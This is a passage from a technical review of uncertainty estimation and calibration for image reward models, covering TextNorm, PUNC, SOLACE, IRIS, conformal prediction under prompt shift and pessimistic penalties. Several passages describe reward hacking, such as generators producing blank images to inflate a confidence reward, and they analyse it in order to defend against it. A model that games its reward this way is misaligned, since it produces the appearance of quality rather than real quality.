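Kim and colleagues also added the components one at a time. Over all TIA2 prompts, PickScore alone had an AUROC of 0.764. Adding random prompts as contrasts lowered it to 0.641, presumably because scoring a picture against an unrelated prompt doesn't help determine whether it shows two dogs or three, and only adds noise. Using contrasts from a language model instead gave an AUROC of 0.780, and adding the ensemble raised it to 0.822.

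The contrasts therefore added 0.016 and the ensemble another 0.042. The comparison doesn't include an ensemble without contrasts, so some of the larger gain may come from using ImageReward as well as PickScore. Both gains are also averages over all the prompts, most of which ask for two objects, so they could hide a larger effect of the contrasts on prompts that ask for many objects.

### Selecting images and fine-tuning with TextNorm

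In their simplest test, Kim and colleagues kept the generator fixed and used each reward to select from up to 256 images per prompt. For 90 TIA2 prompts, annotators compared the four images that each reward ranked highest. They judged TextNorm's selections the better match to the prompt two to three times as often as they preferred those of ImageReward or PickScore. The image quality of TextNorm's selections was similar or slightly worse.

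Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the generator on 30 of these prompts, ten from each set. In the supervised version, the generator made 100 images per prompt, and they trained it to make the ten with the highest rewards more likely, weighting each by its reward. The other version used Black and colleagues' reinforcement learning method. Three annotators then judged 60 sets of four images, comparing the generator fine-tuned with TextNorm with the original and with generators fine-tuned on ImageReward or PickScore.

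Under supervised fine-tuning, TextNorm won about twice as often as it lost on matching the prompt, and image quality was comparable or slightly better. Under reinforcement learning, the gain in matching the prompt was larger, but image quality fell. Kim and colleagues suspect that this is because the TIA2 annotators, whose labels they used to choose TextNorm's settings, looked mainly at whether an image matched its prompt. A more direct reason may be that $a(y)$ cancels. If the reward doesn't measure general appeal, a blurred picture of exactly two dogs can score as high as a beautiful one, and nothing in the reward keeps a strong optimiser from making the picture worse. In that case, better labels for choosing the settings wouldn't help much, and the reward would need a separate term for quality, an option Kim and colleagues also raise.

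In these tests, Kim and colleagues also used each reward to decide when to stop training. They chose the earliest checkpoint at which the number of images scoring above the original generator's peaked. A reward that agrees better with people gives a better stopping point, so TextNorm's wins may come as much from the choice of checkpoint as from the training signal.

Kim and colleagues lightly tuned TextNorm's temperature and variance penalty on TIA2, which also supplied the test prompts, using average precision computed from human labels. They used the plain average for two-object prompts and the variance penalty for the other two sets. Someone with a prompt from outside TIA2 would have to choose between these versions without such labels. The experiments therefore show that TextNorm can improve rankings on kinds of prompts for which people have already labelled images, but not how well it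 works on prompts unfamiliar to whoever sets it up.

### Why 0.7 need not mean 70%

Kim and colleagues call their rewards "confidence-calibrated", but AUROC, average precision and the other measures they report on TIA2 depend only on how a reward ranks the images, so they don't test calibration. TIA2's labels would allow such a test. If TextNorm is calibrated, annotators should have marked as good about 70% of the images whose TextNorm value is near 0.7.

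There is reason to expect a poor result, because TextNorm compares scores across prompts and preference training leaves an arbitrary constant in the scores for each prompt. If the reward model in the example added 0.2 to every score for "three dogs", image A's value would drop from 0.705 to 0.27, although the image hadn't changed. Such a constant can't change the order of the images when there is only one contrast, but it can when there are several, because it gives some contrasts more weight than others.

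The value also depends on the number of contrasts. Kim and colleagues' examples for GPT-4 range from two contrasts (the "Diffusion" sign) to twenty ("A heart made of chocolate"). An image that scores the same under every prompt would get 0.33 with two contrasts and 0.05 with twenty. This matters little in GRPO, which compares images for the same prompt, but it makes a fixed threshold for "unsure" meaningless across prompts.

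Finally, the softmax treats the prompts as descriptions of which only one can be true, but some of the example contrasts can be true alongside the original prompt. The contrasts for "An umbrella on top of a spoon" include "A spoon." and "An umbrella.", which are both true of a correct picture. If the reward model gave high scores to all true descriptions, TextNorm would assign low confidence to a correct picture.

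### What contrasts can and cannot expose

Altering the prompt can reveal that a reward model can't distinguish between similar prompts, a problem that ensembles and feature checks miss. For example, the contrasting prompts for the shop sign in the Ethiopic script might describe the same sign with two letters exchanged. A reward model that can't tell the letters apart should give an image about the same score for every version of the prompt, so TextNorm's value would be low for every image, even if the raw score was high.

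This works only if the contrasts concern the detail that the reward model can't judge. If GPT-4 instead wrote "a shop sign in Arabic script", a reward model might easily tell the two scripts apart and give a misspelt Ethiopic sign a value near 1. The examples guide GPT-4 towards common failures of image generators, which may not be the details that a reward model misjudges.

A reward model that responds to the wording incorrectly is harder to detect. If it treats "six" as "many", a picture of nine dogs will score much higher for "six dogs" than for "two dogs" or "three dogs", and TextNorm will assign high confidence to a wrong image. Adding "nine dogs" as a contrast might expose the error, but only if the reward model distinguishes nine from six. On an unfamiliar prompt, the error that distorts the original score may well distort the scores for similar prompts too.

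The method also multiplies the work of scoring. With twenty contrasts and two reward models, each image needs 42 scores instead of one. (Ctrl-U alters the other input: it generates repeatedly from the same instructions and compares the rewards.)

### Captioning what the generator made

A generator's own uncertainty is in some respects easier to estimate, because doing so requires no reward model. *Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation* (Franchi, Nguyen Trong and colleagues, 2024) introduces PUNC, a method that uses a vision-language model to caption the generated image and then compares the caption with the prompt. Recall is the share of the prompt's content that reappears in the caption, and precision is the share of the caption's content that appears in the prompt. If the prompt mentions a deer, a truck and snow, and the caption mentions a deer,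 snow, trees and a fence, recall is 2/3 and precision is 1/2.

Franchi and colleagues take low recall as a sign of knowledge uncertainty, since the generator has left out something it may not have learned to draw. They take low precision as a sign of label-noise uncertainty (aleatoric, in their terms), since a vague prompt forces the generator to fill in details. They measure overlap either by matching words or by comparing representations from a text encoder.

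Franchi and colleagues tested on four generators whether recall could separate unfamiliar prompts from ordinary ones. With word matching, the average AUROC was 0.91 for descriptions of microscope images and 0.89 for aerial and satellite images, but only 0.57 for textures. They suggest that the generators may have seen textures in training.

A simpler method, which generates two images from the same prompt and compares their pixels, did no better than chance on textures and worse than chance on the other two categories, with an AUROC of 0.39 for aerial images. In those two categories, the images tended to be more alike for unfamiliar prompts than for ordinary ones. A generator can evidently produce similar images of a subject that is supposed to be unfamiliar to it, so consistent output doesn't show that it knows the subject.

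PUNC's high figures may partly reflect how the researchers made the prompts. GPT-4 wrote the ordinary prompts and LLaVA-NeXT wrote the unfamiliar ones from real images, so writing style could explain some of the difference in overlap. Precision with word matching gave a perfect separation on vague prompts, but those prompts consisted of "An image of" and an object's name. Any full caption would therefore contain words that the prompt lacked, whatever the generator had drawn.

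Low recall can also mean that the captioning model failed to recognise something, as Franchi and colleagues acknowledge in more general terms. PUNC would be risky as a training reward. Black and colleagues used a reward that makes almost the same comparison, and it led their generator to write numbers into its pictures.

### Two opposite results on self-confidence

Kim and Cho (2026), in *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards*, do use the generator's confidence as a reward. Their method, SOLACE, takes a finished image in its compressed form $z_0$, mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$, and asks the generator to work out which noise went in:

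$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon, \qquad \text{confidence} = -\log\big(\text{mean squared error of the predicted noise} + \delta\big)$$

Here $t$ is the noise level and $\delta$ is a small constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. SOLACE averages this over several noise levels and eight noise patterns, which are the same for all images in a group. GRPO then rewards the images from which the generator recovers the noise most accurately.

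Fine-tuning raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's accuracy on GenEval from 0.65 to 0.71 and its score for legible text from 0.61 to 0.67. Scores from human-preference models barely changed, though 40 participants in a user study preferred the fine-tuned generator's images for both realism and match to the prompt. Kim and Cho acknowledge that the link between confidence and human preference is weak.

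Kim and Cho also applied SOLACE to a generator that had already trained on PickScore. That training had lowered its GenEval accuracy to 0.54, and SOLACE raised it to 0.77. Its average PickScore fell from 23.50 to 22.73, which they call a mild loss. But the generator scored 22.34 before any fine-tuning, so SOLACE removed about two thirds of the PickScore gain. Whether it undid reward hacking or real improvement depends on how much of the gain people would have noticed.

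SOLACE's reward can be hacked. When Kim and Cho trained on too many of the denoising steps, or sampled images without guidance (a technique that strengthens the prompt's influence), the images became blank or textureless, and confidence rose sharply because noise is easy to identify on a blank background. A KL penalty alone didn't prevent this, so they trained only on the last 60% of the steps.

The SOLACE paper uses RareBench, a set of prompts for rare combinations, to test whether the method harms uncommon requests. CLIPScore, an automatic measure of how well image and text match, went from 0.2752 to 0.2746 on RareBench, after rising from 0.282 to 0.288 on ordinary prompts. So SOLACE did no measurable damage on rare combinations, but it didn't improve the score there either.

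Chen, Ban and colleagues (2026) found in *IRIS* that the opposite reward, for low self-certainty, works. They used Janus-Pro, which first writes a short description and then produces the image as a sequence of tokens, choosing each from a fixed vocabulary. Self-certainty is the KL divergence from a uniform distribution to the generator's distribution over the next token. It is zero when all tokens are equally likely and grows as the generator gives more of them very low probability.

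The smaller version of Janus-Pro improved from 0.28 to 0.37 on WISE, a benchmark that requires world knowledge, but the larger version gained only 0.01. Fifteen people then chose the best image from three versions of the smaller model on 100 prompts. They chose the IRIS version 45% of the time, a version trained on four external rewards 42%, and the original 13%. Chen and colleagues had picked the two fine-tuned checkpoints by their WISE scores, and some of the 100 prompts came from WISE, which may have widened their lead over the original.

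Rewarding high certainty about the image tokens instead made quality drop quickly, according to four external reward models. But low certainty isn't good in itself, since adjusting the weights directly to minimise certainty, without GRPO, led to meaningless images within hundreds of steps. IRIS also barely changed the smaller generator's accuracy on GenEval's counting prompts (0.42 before, 0.41 after), while the four external rewards raised it to 0.50.

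The two results conflict less than they seem to. SOLACE measures how well a generator can remove noise from a finished picture, and IRIS measures how many ways of continuing an unfinished picture are plausible under the generator. Both kinds of confidence tend to be high for plain images. Chen and colleagues observed that high certainty produces simple, uniform pictures, and Kim and Cho's generator produced textureless ones when they pushed confidence too far. Moderately increasing confidence may help a diffusion model draw what the prompt asks for, while reducing it may add detail to a token-based generator's pictures. Neither paper tests both rewards on the same generator, so the architecture, the measure and the starting point could each explain the difference.

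### The generator's confidence and the reward model's errors

None of the three generator papers compares its signal with a reward model's errors. One could do this by computing the signal for images that people have already ranked and checking whether the reward model is wrong more often where the generator is unsure. There is no strong reason to expect a close relationship, because the two networks usually learn from different data and do different jobs. The generator's confidence also shifts during fine-tuning, and SOLACE worked better with confidence from the changing generator than from a frozen copy. A fixed reward model's errors on a given image stay the same throughout.

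Suppose a generator has trained on thousands of photographs of Ethiopic shop signs and the reward model has seen none. The generator may be justifiably confident while the reward model favours whichever sign is brighter. The reverse can happen with a prompt for six teddy bears. The generator is unsure and often draws five or seven, but an object detector used as the reward may count the bears correctly. Giving the reward more weight where the generator is confident would apply the unreliable scores for the signs at full strength and weaken the correct feedback on the teddy bears, which the generator still needs.

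## How can an uncertainty estimate be calibrated when the prompts have shifted?

An ensemble's spread, a learned variance and a TextNorm value have no fixed relation to how often the reward model is wrong, but developers can calibrate them with human labels. They keep some labelled examples out of training, compare the estimate with people's judgements on this calibration set, and rescale it until the two agree. The correction holds for prompts and images like those in the calibration set. When the prompts shift, developers have to reweight the old labels, collect new ones or accept a weaker guarantee. The main experiments on these options used text, molecules and aerofoil measurements, so their numbers may not apply to images.

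### One temperature for every prompt

Temperature scaling divides every score gap by the same number $T$ before the Bradley-Terry formula turns it into a probability:

$$P(\text{image 1 preferred}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{T}\right)$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 moves every prediction towards 50%, and one below 1 moves it away from 50%. Developers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on held-out comparisons. Changing $T$ doesn't affect the ranking of the images. If all the scores are three times too large, $T = 3$ corrects them.

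Pairs with the same gap still get the same probability, whatever the prompt. Suppose the gap is 2.2, which the unscaled formula converts to 90%. On familiar prompts, people choose the higher-scoring image 90% of the time, so the right temperature is 1. On prompts for six objects, they choose it only 60% of the time, so the right temperature is about 5.4. A temperature fitted on the familiar prompts therefore gives a probability 30 points too high on the counting prompts. Fitting on an equal mixture gives $T = 2$ and a prediction of 75% everywhere, which is 15 points too low for the familiar prompts and 15 points too high for the counting prompts.

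No temperature can calibrate predictions for a group of prompts on which people usually choose the *lower*-scoring image, as happened with ImageReward on TIA2's prompt for six airplanes. A very large $T$ brings the predicted chance that people prefer the higher-scoring image down to about 50%, and lowering it further would require reversing the ranking.

LeVine and colleagues' results with translated text give a rough idea of the error that remains after calibrating on English data alone. If every comparison had the average confidence, a temperature of about 2 would correct their reward model's overconfidence on English data. The same temperature would remove most of the error on translated text, but it would leave the model overconfident on translated summaries (about 71% confidence, 66% accuracy) and slightly underconfident with translated prompts (about 68% confidence, 70% accuracy).

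### An interval from sorted errors

Conformal prediction puts an interval around a prediction and guarantees how often the interval contains the true value. The true value must be something people can observe. A Bradley-Terry score doesn't qualify, because each prompt has its own arbitrary zero point. The mean of five people's ratings of an image on a scale from 1 to 5 can be used instead. The reward model then has to predict that mean, so developers must either train it on ratings or use separate data to fit a conversion from its scores to ratings.

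Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, describe the common "split" version of the method, which works as follows:

1. Train the predictor and then leave it unchanged.
2. Collect $n$ new images with human ratings, and for each one compute the absolute difference between the predicted and the actual mean rating.
3. Sort these errors and take the one in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable share of misses.
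4. For a new image, add and subtract that error from the prediction.

With 99 calibration images and a target of 90%, $k$ is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.8 and the model predicts a rating of 3.4 for a new image, the interval runs from 2.6 to 4.2.

The proof of the guarantee uses only ranks. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among the 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This argument requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration examples and the new one would not change their joint distribution. The guarantee holds even if the reward model is very inaccurate, but the intervals will then be wide. With too few labels, the method cannot give a finite interval. With nine calibration images, a 90% interval uses the largest error. With eight,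 $k$ is still 9 but there is no ninth error, so the interval has to cover the whole scale.

In this simple form, every image gets an interval of the same width, so the widths don't help in deciding which scores to trust. Developers can fix this by dividing each calibration error by an uncertainty estimate, such as an ensemble's spread, before sorting. The resulting threshold is then multiplied by each new image's spread to set its interval. If the threshold is 2.5, an image with a spread of 0.1 gets an interval of ±0.25, and one with a spread of 0.4 gets ±1. This corrects spreads that are too small by the same factor on every image, but it doesn't help with images on which all the ensemble members make the same error. Coverage can still average 90% while nearly all the misses fall on such images.

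### What a shift does to the guarantee

If the calibration set consists of everyday captions and the generator now receives other prompts, the new error no longer has an equal chance of taking each position. The possible loss depends on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same thing. Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *C-GRPO*, a paper on training language models, prove a bound of this kind:

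$$\text{coverage on target data} \;\ge\; 1 - \alpha - d - \frac{1}{n+1}$$

where $d$ is the distance. The last term is half a percentage point for 200 calibration examples. Leaving it aside, a 90% interval keeps a guarantee of only 60% at a distance of 0.3. One can pair draws from the two distributions so that they coincide 70% of the time, and in the worst case the interval misses in all the remaining 30%.

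For prompts, the distance can easily reach 1. If every target prompt asks for a shop sign in the Ethiopic script and no calibration prompt does, such a request has probability 1 among target prompts and 0 among calibration prompts. Coverage might still be good, but the calibration labels no longer guarantee any. Developers can find a lower bound on the distance without labels by training a classifier to tell calibration prompts from target prompts. If its true accuracy on equal numbers of new prompts from each set is $a$, the distance is at least $2a - 1$. An accuracy of 95% means the distance is at least 0.9, so a 90% interval has no guaranteed coverage.

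Tibshirani and colleagues tested a milder shift on 1,503 NASA measurements of aerofoil noise. Over 5,000 random splits, intervals with a 90% target covered 90.2% of test points on average when the test data had the same distribution as the calibration data. When they resampled the test points to favour certain values of two of the five inputs, average coverage fell to 82.2%.

### Reweighting the old labels

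Some calibration prompts may resemble the target prompts more than others do, and weighted conformal prediction gives these more influence. The weight of an example $x$ is the ratio of its probability in the target data to its probability in the calibration data:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{calibration}}(x)}$$

If counting prompts make up 5% of the calibration set and 20% of the target prompts, each gets a weight of 4. The threshold is then the error below which 90% of the total weight lies, including the new image's own weight. Tibshirani and colleagues prove that this restores the guarantee when the weights are exactly right. With the true weights, coverage on their shifted aerofoil data rose to 90.8%.

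The proof assumes covariate shift, meaning the inputs change but people's judgements of a given input do not. For image rewards, the input is the prompt together with the image. The assumption is plausible if the same kind of people rate the images, but wrong if, say, the new users are illustrators who dislike what earlier users liked.

Large weights use up the calibration data. A common formula for the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would be about as informative, is

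$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Suppose 10 of 1,000 calibration prompts have a weight of 50 and the other 990 have a weight of 0.1. The weights sum to 599 and their squares to about 25,010, so the effective sample size is $599^2/25{,}010$, or about 14. If a new image also has a weight of 50, the total is 649, and the new image and each of the ten heavy examples hold 7.7% of it. With a target of 90%, 10% of the weight may lie above the threshold. The new image takes up 7.7 of those 10 percentage points, which leaves too little for even one heavy example, so the threshold can't be lower than the largest error among those ten. A single careless rating could therefore set the interval's width for every prompt of that kind. With a target of 95%, the interval would have to be infinite, because the new image's weight alone exceeds the 5% allowed above the threshold.

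In practice the weights are unknown, but developers can estimate them from unlabelled target prompts and images, for example with the classifier described above. If the two sets are equally large, an example that the classifier gives a 90% chance of being target data gets a weight of 9. Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) point out in *KMM-CP* that such estimates can become extreme where the two sets barely overlap, and that the exact guarantee no longer holds when the weights are estimated. They instead choose weights, up to a fixed maximum, that make the calibration set's average features match the target set's. On tests that predict properties of molecules, this reduced the gap between actual and intended coverage by more than half compared with existing methods.

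Their bound on the remaining error has one part for imperfect matching and another that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$. The second part is too loose to use as a margin of error. Keeping it within 5 percentage points with 90% probability would require an effective sample size of about 15,000. At an effective sample size of 14, the bound exceeds 100%, which makes it uninformative.

Where the calibration set has no examples, the ratio divides by zero and the weights are undefined. Raising the weight of English shop signs doesn't show how people rate Ethiopic ones. Laghuvarapu and colleagues handle this with a selective version, in which they drop target examples that lack similar calibration examples and claim coverage only for the rest. A developer of image rewards could send the dropped prompts to human raters. But the method measures similarity by features, so if the encoder's features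 don't capture a sign's script, the sign will be kept with an ordinary weight and an unjustified interval.

### A separate threshold for each kind of prompt

Developers can divide prompts into groups, label some images in each, and compute a threshold for each group instead of estimating weights. Prompts that specify a number of objects might need ±1.4 on the rating scale, while portraits might need ±0.5. Developers can also set a temperature for each group in the same way.

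Calibrating each group separately takes many labels. Coverage matches the target exactly only on average over possible calibration sets, and a small set can give a threshold that is far off. The actual coverage of a 90% interval has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points with 99 labelled images in a group, and about 9 points with nine. Six groups of 99 images with five ratings each require 2,970 ratings.

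The choice of groups matters too. ImageReward ranked TIA2's images well when the prompt asked for two of an object, but no better than chance when it asked for six. A single "counting" group would average over these prompts, making the intervals too narrow for six objects. Splitting groups more finely can't fully solve this. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) note that exact coverage for every individual prompt is impossible without strong assumptions, unless the intervals are too wide to be useful. Their method allows groups to overlap, so a request for six Ethiopic signs could belong to both a counting group and a lettering group. A quantile regression with a term for each group then finds a threshold that achieves the intended coverage in both.

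Cherian and colleagues removed doubtful claims from language models' answers so that, with a stated probability, no false claim remained. When the removal thresholds were right only on average across prompts, the answers were free of false claims much less often on subjects that were probably rare in the model's training data. Requiring a 90% probability on every prompt also removed most of the text. They therefore let the stated probability vary between prompts so that at least 70% of the claims would usually survive. On medical questions, the stated probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85% and matched the observed frequencies. For images, if a 90% interval would span nearly the whole scale on prompts for six objects, the equivalent would be to give a 60% interval and check that it is right 60% of the time.

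### Three language-model methods from 2026

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model called UARM on ratings of text. For each response, UARM predicts quantiles of the rating. Eleven quantiles, for example, enclose ten slices, each of which should have a 10% chance of containing the rating. For each response in a calibration set, they take the narrowest single slice, then the narrowest run of two neighbouring slices, and so on until the run contains the actual rating. If eight slices are enough for the required share of the calibration set, the interval for a new response is its narrowest run of eight. The interval's width therefore varies with the response, and they use that width to reduce the influence of uncertain responses in GRPO.

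They tested whether low uncertainty identifies accurate predictions by keeping the half of the responses with the narrowest intervals and measuring the mean squared error on that half:

| Dataset | Random half | Plain split conformal | Best competing method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.611 | 0.544 | 0.396 | 0.387 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.481 | 1.345 | 0.403 | 0.383 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.173 | 0.159 | 0.042 | 0.013 |

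Plain split conformal prediction did little better than random selection, as expected, since it gives every response an interval of the same width. UARM had the lowest error on all three datasets, though its lead is small on two of them and may partly come from better predictions of the rating itself. The comparison shows that the intervals are useful for ranking responses, but it doesn't show that 90% of them contain the rating, because it doesn't measure coverage.

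Pan and colleagues calibrate only once, on a fifth of the original training data. They prove that coverage approaches the target for nearly every individual response, assuming that the predicted quantiles converge to the true ones and the test data comes from the same distribution. Unfamiliar prompts violate both assumptions. Pan and colleagues claim in the abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but their experiments measure only prediction on fixed datasets, and they leave broader tests in reinforcement learning to future work. They also list severe distribution shift during training as a limitation.

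C-GRPO instead uses conformal thresholds to decide how many answers a language model should sample for each question during training. Sampling stops once the calibrated set of plausible answers contains only one. A program checks the answers against known solutions, so there is no learned reward model whose uncertainty estimates could be wrong. On six benchmarks, C-GRPO sampled 49% to 70% fewer answers at about the same accuracy.

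Its relevance to shifted prompts lies in one experiment. Fayyazi and colleagues trained and calibrated a model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a coverage target of 88%, and then measured coverage on other sets:

| Test questions | Estimated distance | Calculated minimum | Observed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.00 | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.06 | 81.5% | 83.6% |
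| MATH-500 | 0.15 | 72.5% | 76.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 0.29 | 58.5% | 70.4% |

Coverage fell by 17.5 points from the familiar questions to the science questions. It stayed above the calculated minimum throughout, but that minimum isn't proven. Fayyazi and colleagues used three features to estimate the distance: how often the model solved the questions, how much the length of its responses varied, and how many words the questions shared with the calibration set. Two sets of questions can look alike on these features and differ in other ways, so the true distance may be larger. The test also used only four sets of questions and one model, too few to establish how quickly coverage usually falls.

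When the researchers trained and calibrated a model on GPQA-Diamond itself, coverage was 43.9% against a target of 44%. C-GRPO lowers its coverage target when the model rarely finds a correct answer, so calibrating on the target questions can make the stated coverage accurate but still low.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, avoid the need for ratings by applying conformal prediction to preferences. Given two responses, the method returns the set of outcomes it can't rule out, which is either a win for one response or a win for either. It then converts this set into limits on the hidden difference between the responses' rewards. Suppose that, for pairs of images, the set misses people's actual choice at most 5% of the time overall. The chance of a miss can then exceed 25% for at most a fifth of the pairs, since otherwise the overall rate would be above 5%. If the set for a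 pair contains only "image 1 wins", the method therefore puts the probability that people choose image 1 at 75% or more, which corresponds to a reward difference of at least 1.1. Limits set this way are correct for at least 80% of pairs. They apply to the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the arbitrary zero point of the reward scale cancels out.

The conversion assumes that the Bradley-Terry formula, or its extension to rankings, correctly describes how people choose. If the true probabilities differ from the formula's by 5 percentage points on average, the bound on the share of wrong limits doubles in this example, from 20% to 40%. The method also assumes that calibration and target pairs are exchangeable, so it does not by itself protect against shifted prompts.

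LatentCP-DPO trains a language model on the least favourable preference probabilities within these limits. In the example, that stops training from pushing the predicted preference above 75%. On Nectar, a dataset of ranked responses, the trained model's sets of possible rankings were 2.78% smaller than those of ordinary direct preference optimisation for the same intended coverage. Its accuracy on pairs was almost the same (66.6% compared with 66.5%). Liu and colleagues also prove that the caution can leave a bias that more unlabelled training examples don't remove.

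None of the three papers tests image rewards, though suitable data exists. The reward model in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* returns a single score without an interval, but it was trained on about five million votes on images from more than 100 generators, collected between April 2025 and June 2026. With such votes, developers could hold out the newest generators or a few kinds of prompt, calibrate on the rest, and measure how much coverage drops on the held-out votes. Votes could be used to calibrate temperatures and preference sets, but intervals for a mean rating need absolute ratings, such as those annotators gave the clothing pictures in TryOnReward.

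### Why calibration ages during training

Even if the prompts stay the same, each update to the generator changes the images it produces. A calibration set made with the starting generator measures the reward model's errors on that generator's images, but after a few hundred updates the reward model may be scoring images unlike any in the set.

The KL divergence between the current generator and the one that made the calibration images limits how much coverage an interval can lose. By Pinsker's inequality, which Fayyazi and colleagues use for a similar purpose, the total variation distance between the two is at most $\sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$, and coverage falls by no more than that distance. If the divergence is 0.02, the distance is at most 0.1, so a 90% interval is still guaranteed at least 80% coverage. At 0.18 the guarantee is 60%, and at 1.62 it is zero. Training with a KL penalty already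 estimates this divergence when the reference model is the starting generator, so developers can track the guarantee without estimating anything else.

Coverage can fall less than this, but fine-tuning probably does more harm than random drift of the same size. Fine-tuning favours images that the reward model overrates, so the misses will tend to be overestimates, which lead to reward hacking.

Selecting the top-scoring images weakens the coverage guarantee even before the first training update. If a group has 16 images and each interval has a 90% chance of covering the true rating, an average of 1.6 intervals per group may miss. Overrated images are more likely than others to rank first, so coverage for top-scoring images can be well below 90%. To guarantee that all 16 intervals cover the true ratings in at least 90% of groups, developers can divide the permitted 10% miss rate by 16 and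 calibrate each interval at about 99.4%. This requires at least 159 calibration images and produces much wider intervals.

C-GRPO keeps its calibration up to date by recalibrating every 50 training steps on new answers from the current model. With thresholds fixed at the start, it still sampled 18.2 answers per question at the end of training, compared with 10.4 when it recalibrated. Recalibration takes little human effort because a program labels the new answers, but it took about 7% of total computing time in the main set-up and 36% to 47% in a short test with the released code's default settings. New images, however, need new human ratings. Recalibrating every 50 steps over 1,000 steps, with 99 images each time and five ratings per image, would take 9,900 ratings for every group of prompts.

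### Checking the estimate with new labels

Because the theory guarantees little after a large shift, the most reliable approach is to measure coverage directly on the target prompts. Before collecting any labels, developers should write down the groups of prompts, the claim they want to test and the shortfall they would accept. They should then draw prompts at random from those the generator will receive in training or use, and generate images with the current checkpoint. Raters shouldn't see the scores. A separate sample of top-scoring images is also worth labelling, since these influence training the most.

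Developers can test intervals by computing the share of mean ratings that fall inside them in each group. If a group has 200 images and true coverage is 90%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so an observed coverage of 82% would be strong evidence that true coverage is below 90%. Each image needs the same number of ratings as in the calibration set, because a mean of two ratings varies more than a mean of five and would fall outside the interval more often even if nothing else had changed. For predicted preferences, developers can compute the calibration error in each group, using a few broad bins.

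Researchers should also report the width of the intervals, since an interval from 1 to 5 always passes the check. If a group fails, half of its new labels can be used to set a new threshold or temperature and the other half to test it. Using the same labels for both would make the correction look better than it is. The result applies to that checkpoint, and the KL divergence since the last check is a reasonable guide to when to check again.

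The check also depends on the raters' ability to judge whether the image shows what the prompt asks for. People who can't read Ethiopic would rate the shop sign by its colours and sharpness. An interval calibrated on their ratings could cover 90% of similar ratings without reflecting whether the sign is spelled correctly.

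## Should uncertainty be subtracted from the reward?

The simplest way to use an uncertainty estimate in training is to replace the reward model's score with a more cautious one:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,u(x,y)$$

Here $r$ is the score for image $y$ and prompt $x$, $u$ is its uncertainty, for example from an ensemble, and $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution. Researchers call this approach pessimism and the result a lower confidence bound. The case for pessimism is strongest when the reward model will get no further labels. But the penalty has no effect if all images for a prompt are equally uncertain. Where developers can buy new labels, there is also a good argument for adding the uncertainty instead.

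### Why the highest scores tend to be too high

Suppose a generator makes 16 images that people would like equally well. Eight resemble the reward model's training data, and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. The other eight are unfamiliar, and their errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the errors are independent and Gaussian with mean zero, the largest of eight errors averages 1.42 standard deviations. On average, the highest score is therefore about 0.14 too high among the familiar images and about 0.71 too high among the unfamiliar ones, so training on these scores favours unfamiliar images that are no better. Subtracting two standard deviations from each score changes these averages to −0.06 and −0.29, so the best-scoring familiar image now tends to score higher than the best-scoring unfamiliar one.

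A short proof makes the argument more general. Let $r^*$ be the true reward, and assume that no score is wrong by more than its $u$. If $\hat y$ is the image with the highest value of $r-u$, then for any other image $y$,

$$r^*(\hat y) \;\ge\; r(\hat y)-u(\hat y) \;\ge\; r(y)-u(y) \;\ge\; r^*(y)-2u(y)$$

The chosen image is therefore worse than $y$ by at most $2u(y)$. If we choose the image with the highest plain score instead, the same steps give a limit of $u(y)+u(\hat y)$, which includes the uncertainty of the chosen image. Suppose a good, familiar image has an uncertainty of 0.05 and the highest plain score belongs to an unfamiliar image with an uncertainty of 0.8. The chosen image could then be worse than the familiar one by up to 0.85 without the penalty and up to 0.1 with it. Pessimism guarantees a result nearly as good as the best image with low uncertainty, but it may miss a better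 image whose uncertainty is high.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which uses pessimism to select among a language model's answers, says the uncertainty estimate should be small for typical answers and large for atypical ones, so that the score after subtraction stays below the true reward but close to it for good answers. When an ensemble's members share an error, they agree with each other and the estimate is too small.

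### How large should the penalty be?

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a penalty from the KL weight $\beta$. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They treat the reward of a response as a random quantity and imagine an adversary who can replace its distribution with a worse one, at a cost of $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two. The adversary's best choice leaves a reward of

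$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

For a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, this is exactly $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a standard deviation of 0.2, the penalty $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ is 0.2.

The formula also connects the rules that Coste and colleagues tried with ensembles of language reward models. A very large $\beta$ gives the average score, a very small one gives the lowest score, and the Gaussian version gives the average minus a multiple of the variance. Take an ensemble in which eight members score an image at 0.9 and two score it at 0.1, so that the average is 0.74:

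| $\beta$ | Exact formula | Gaussian version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.40 |

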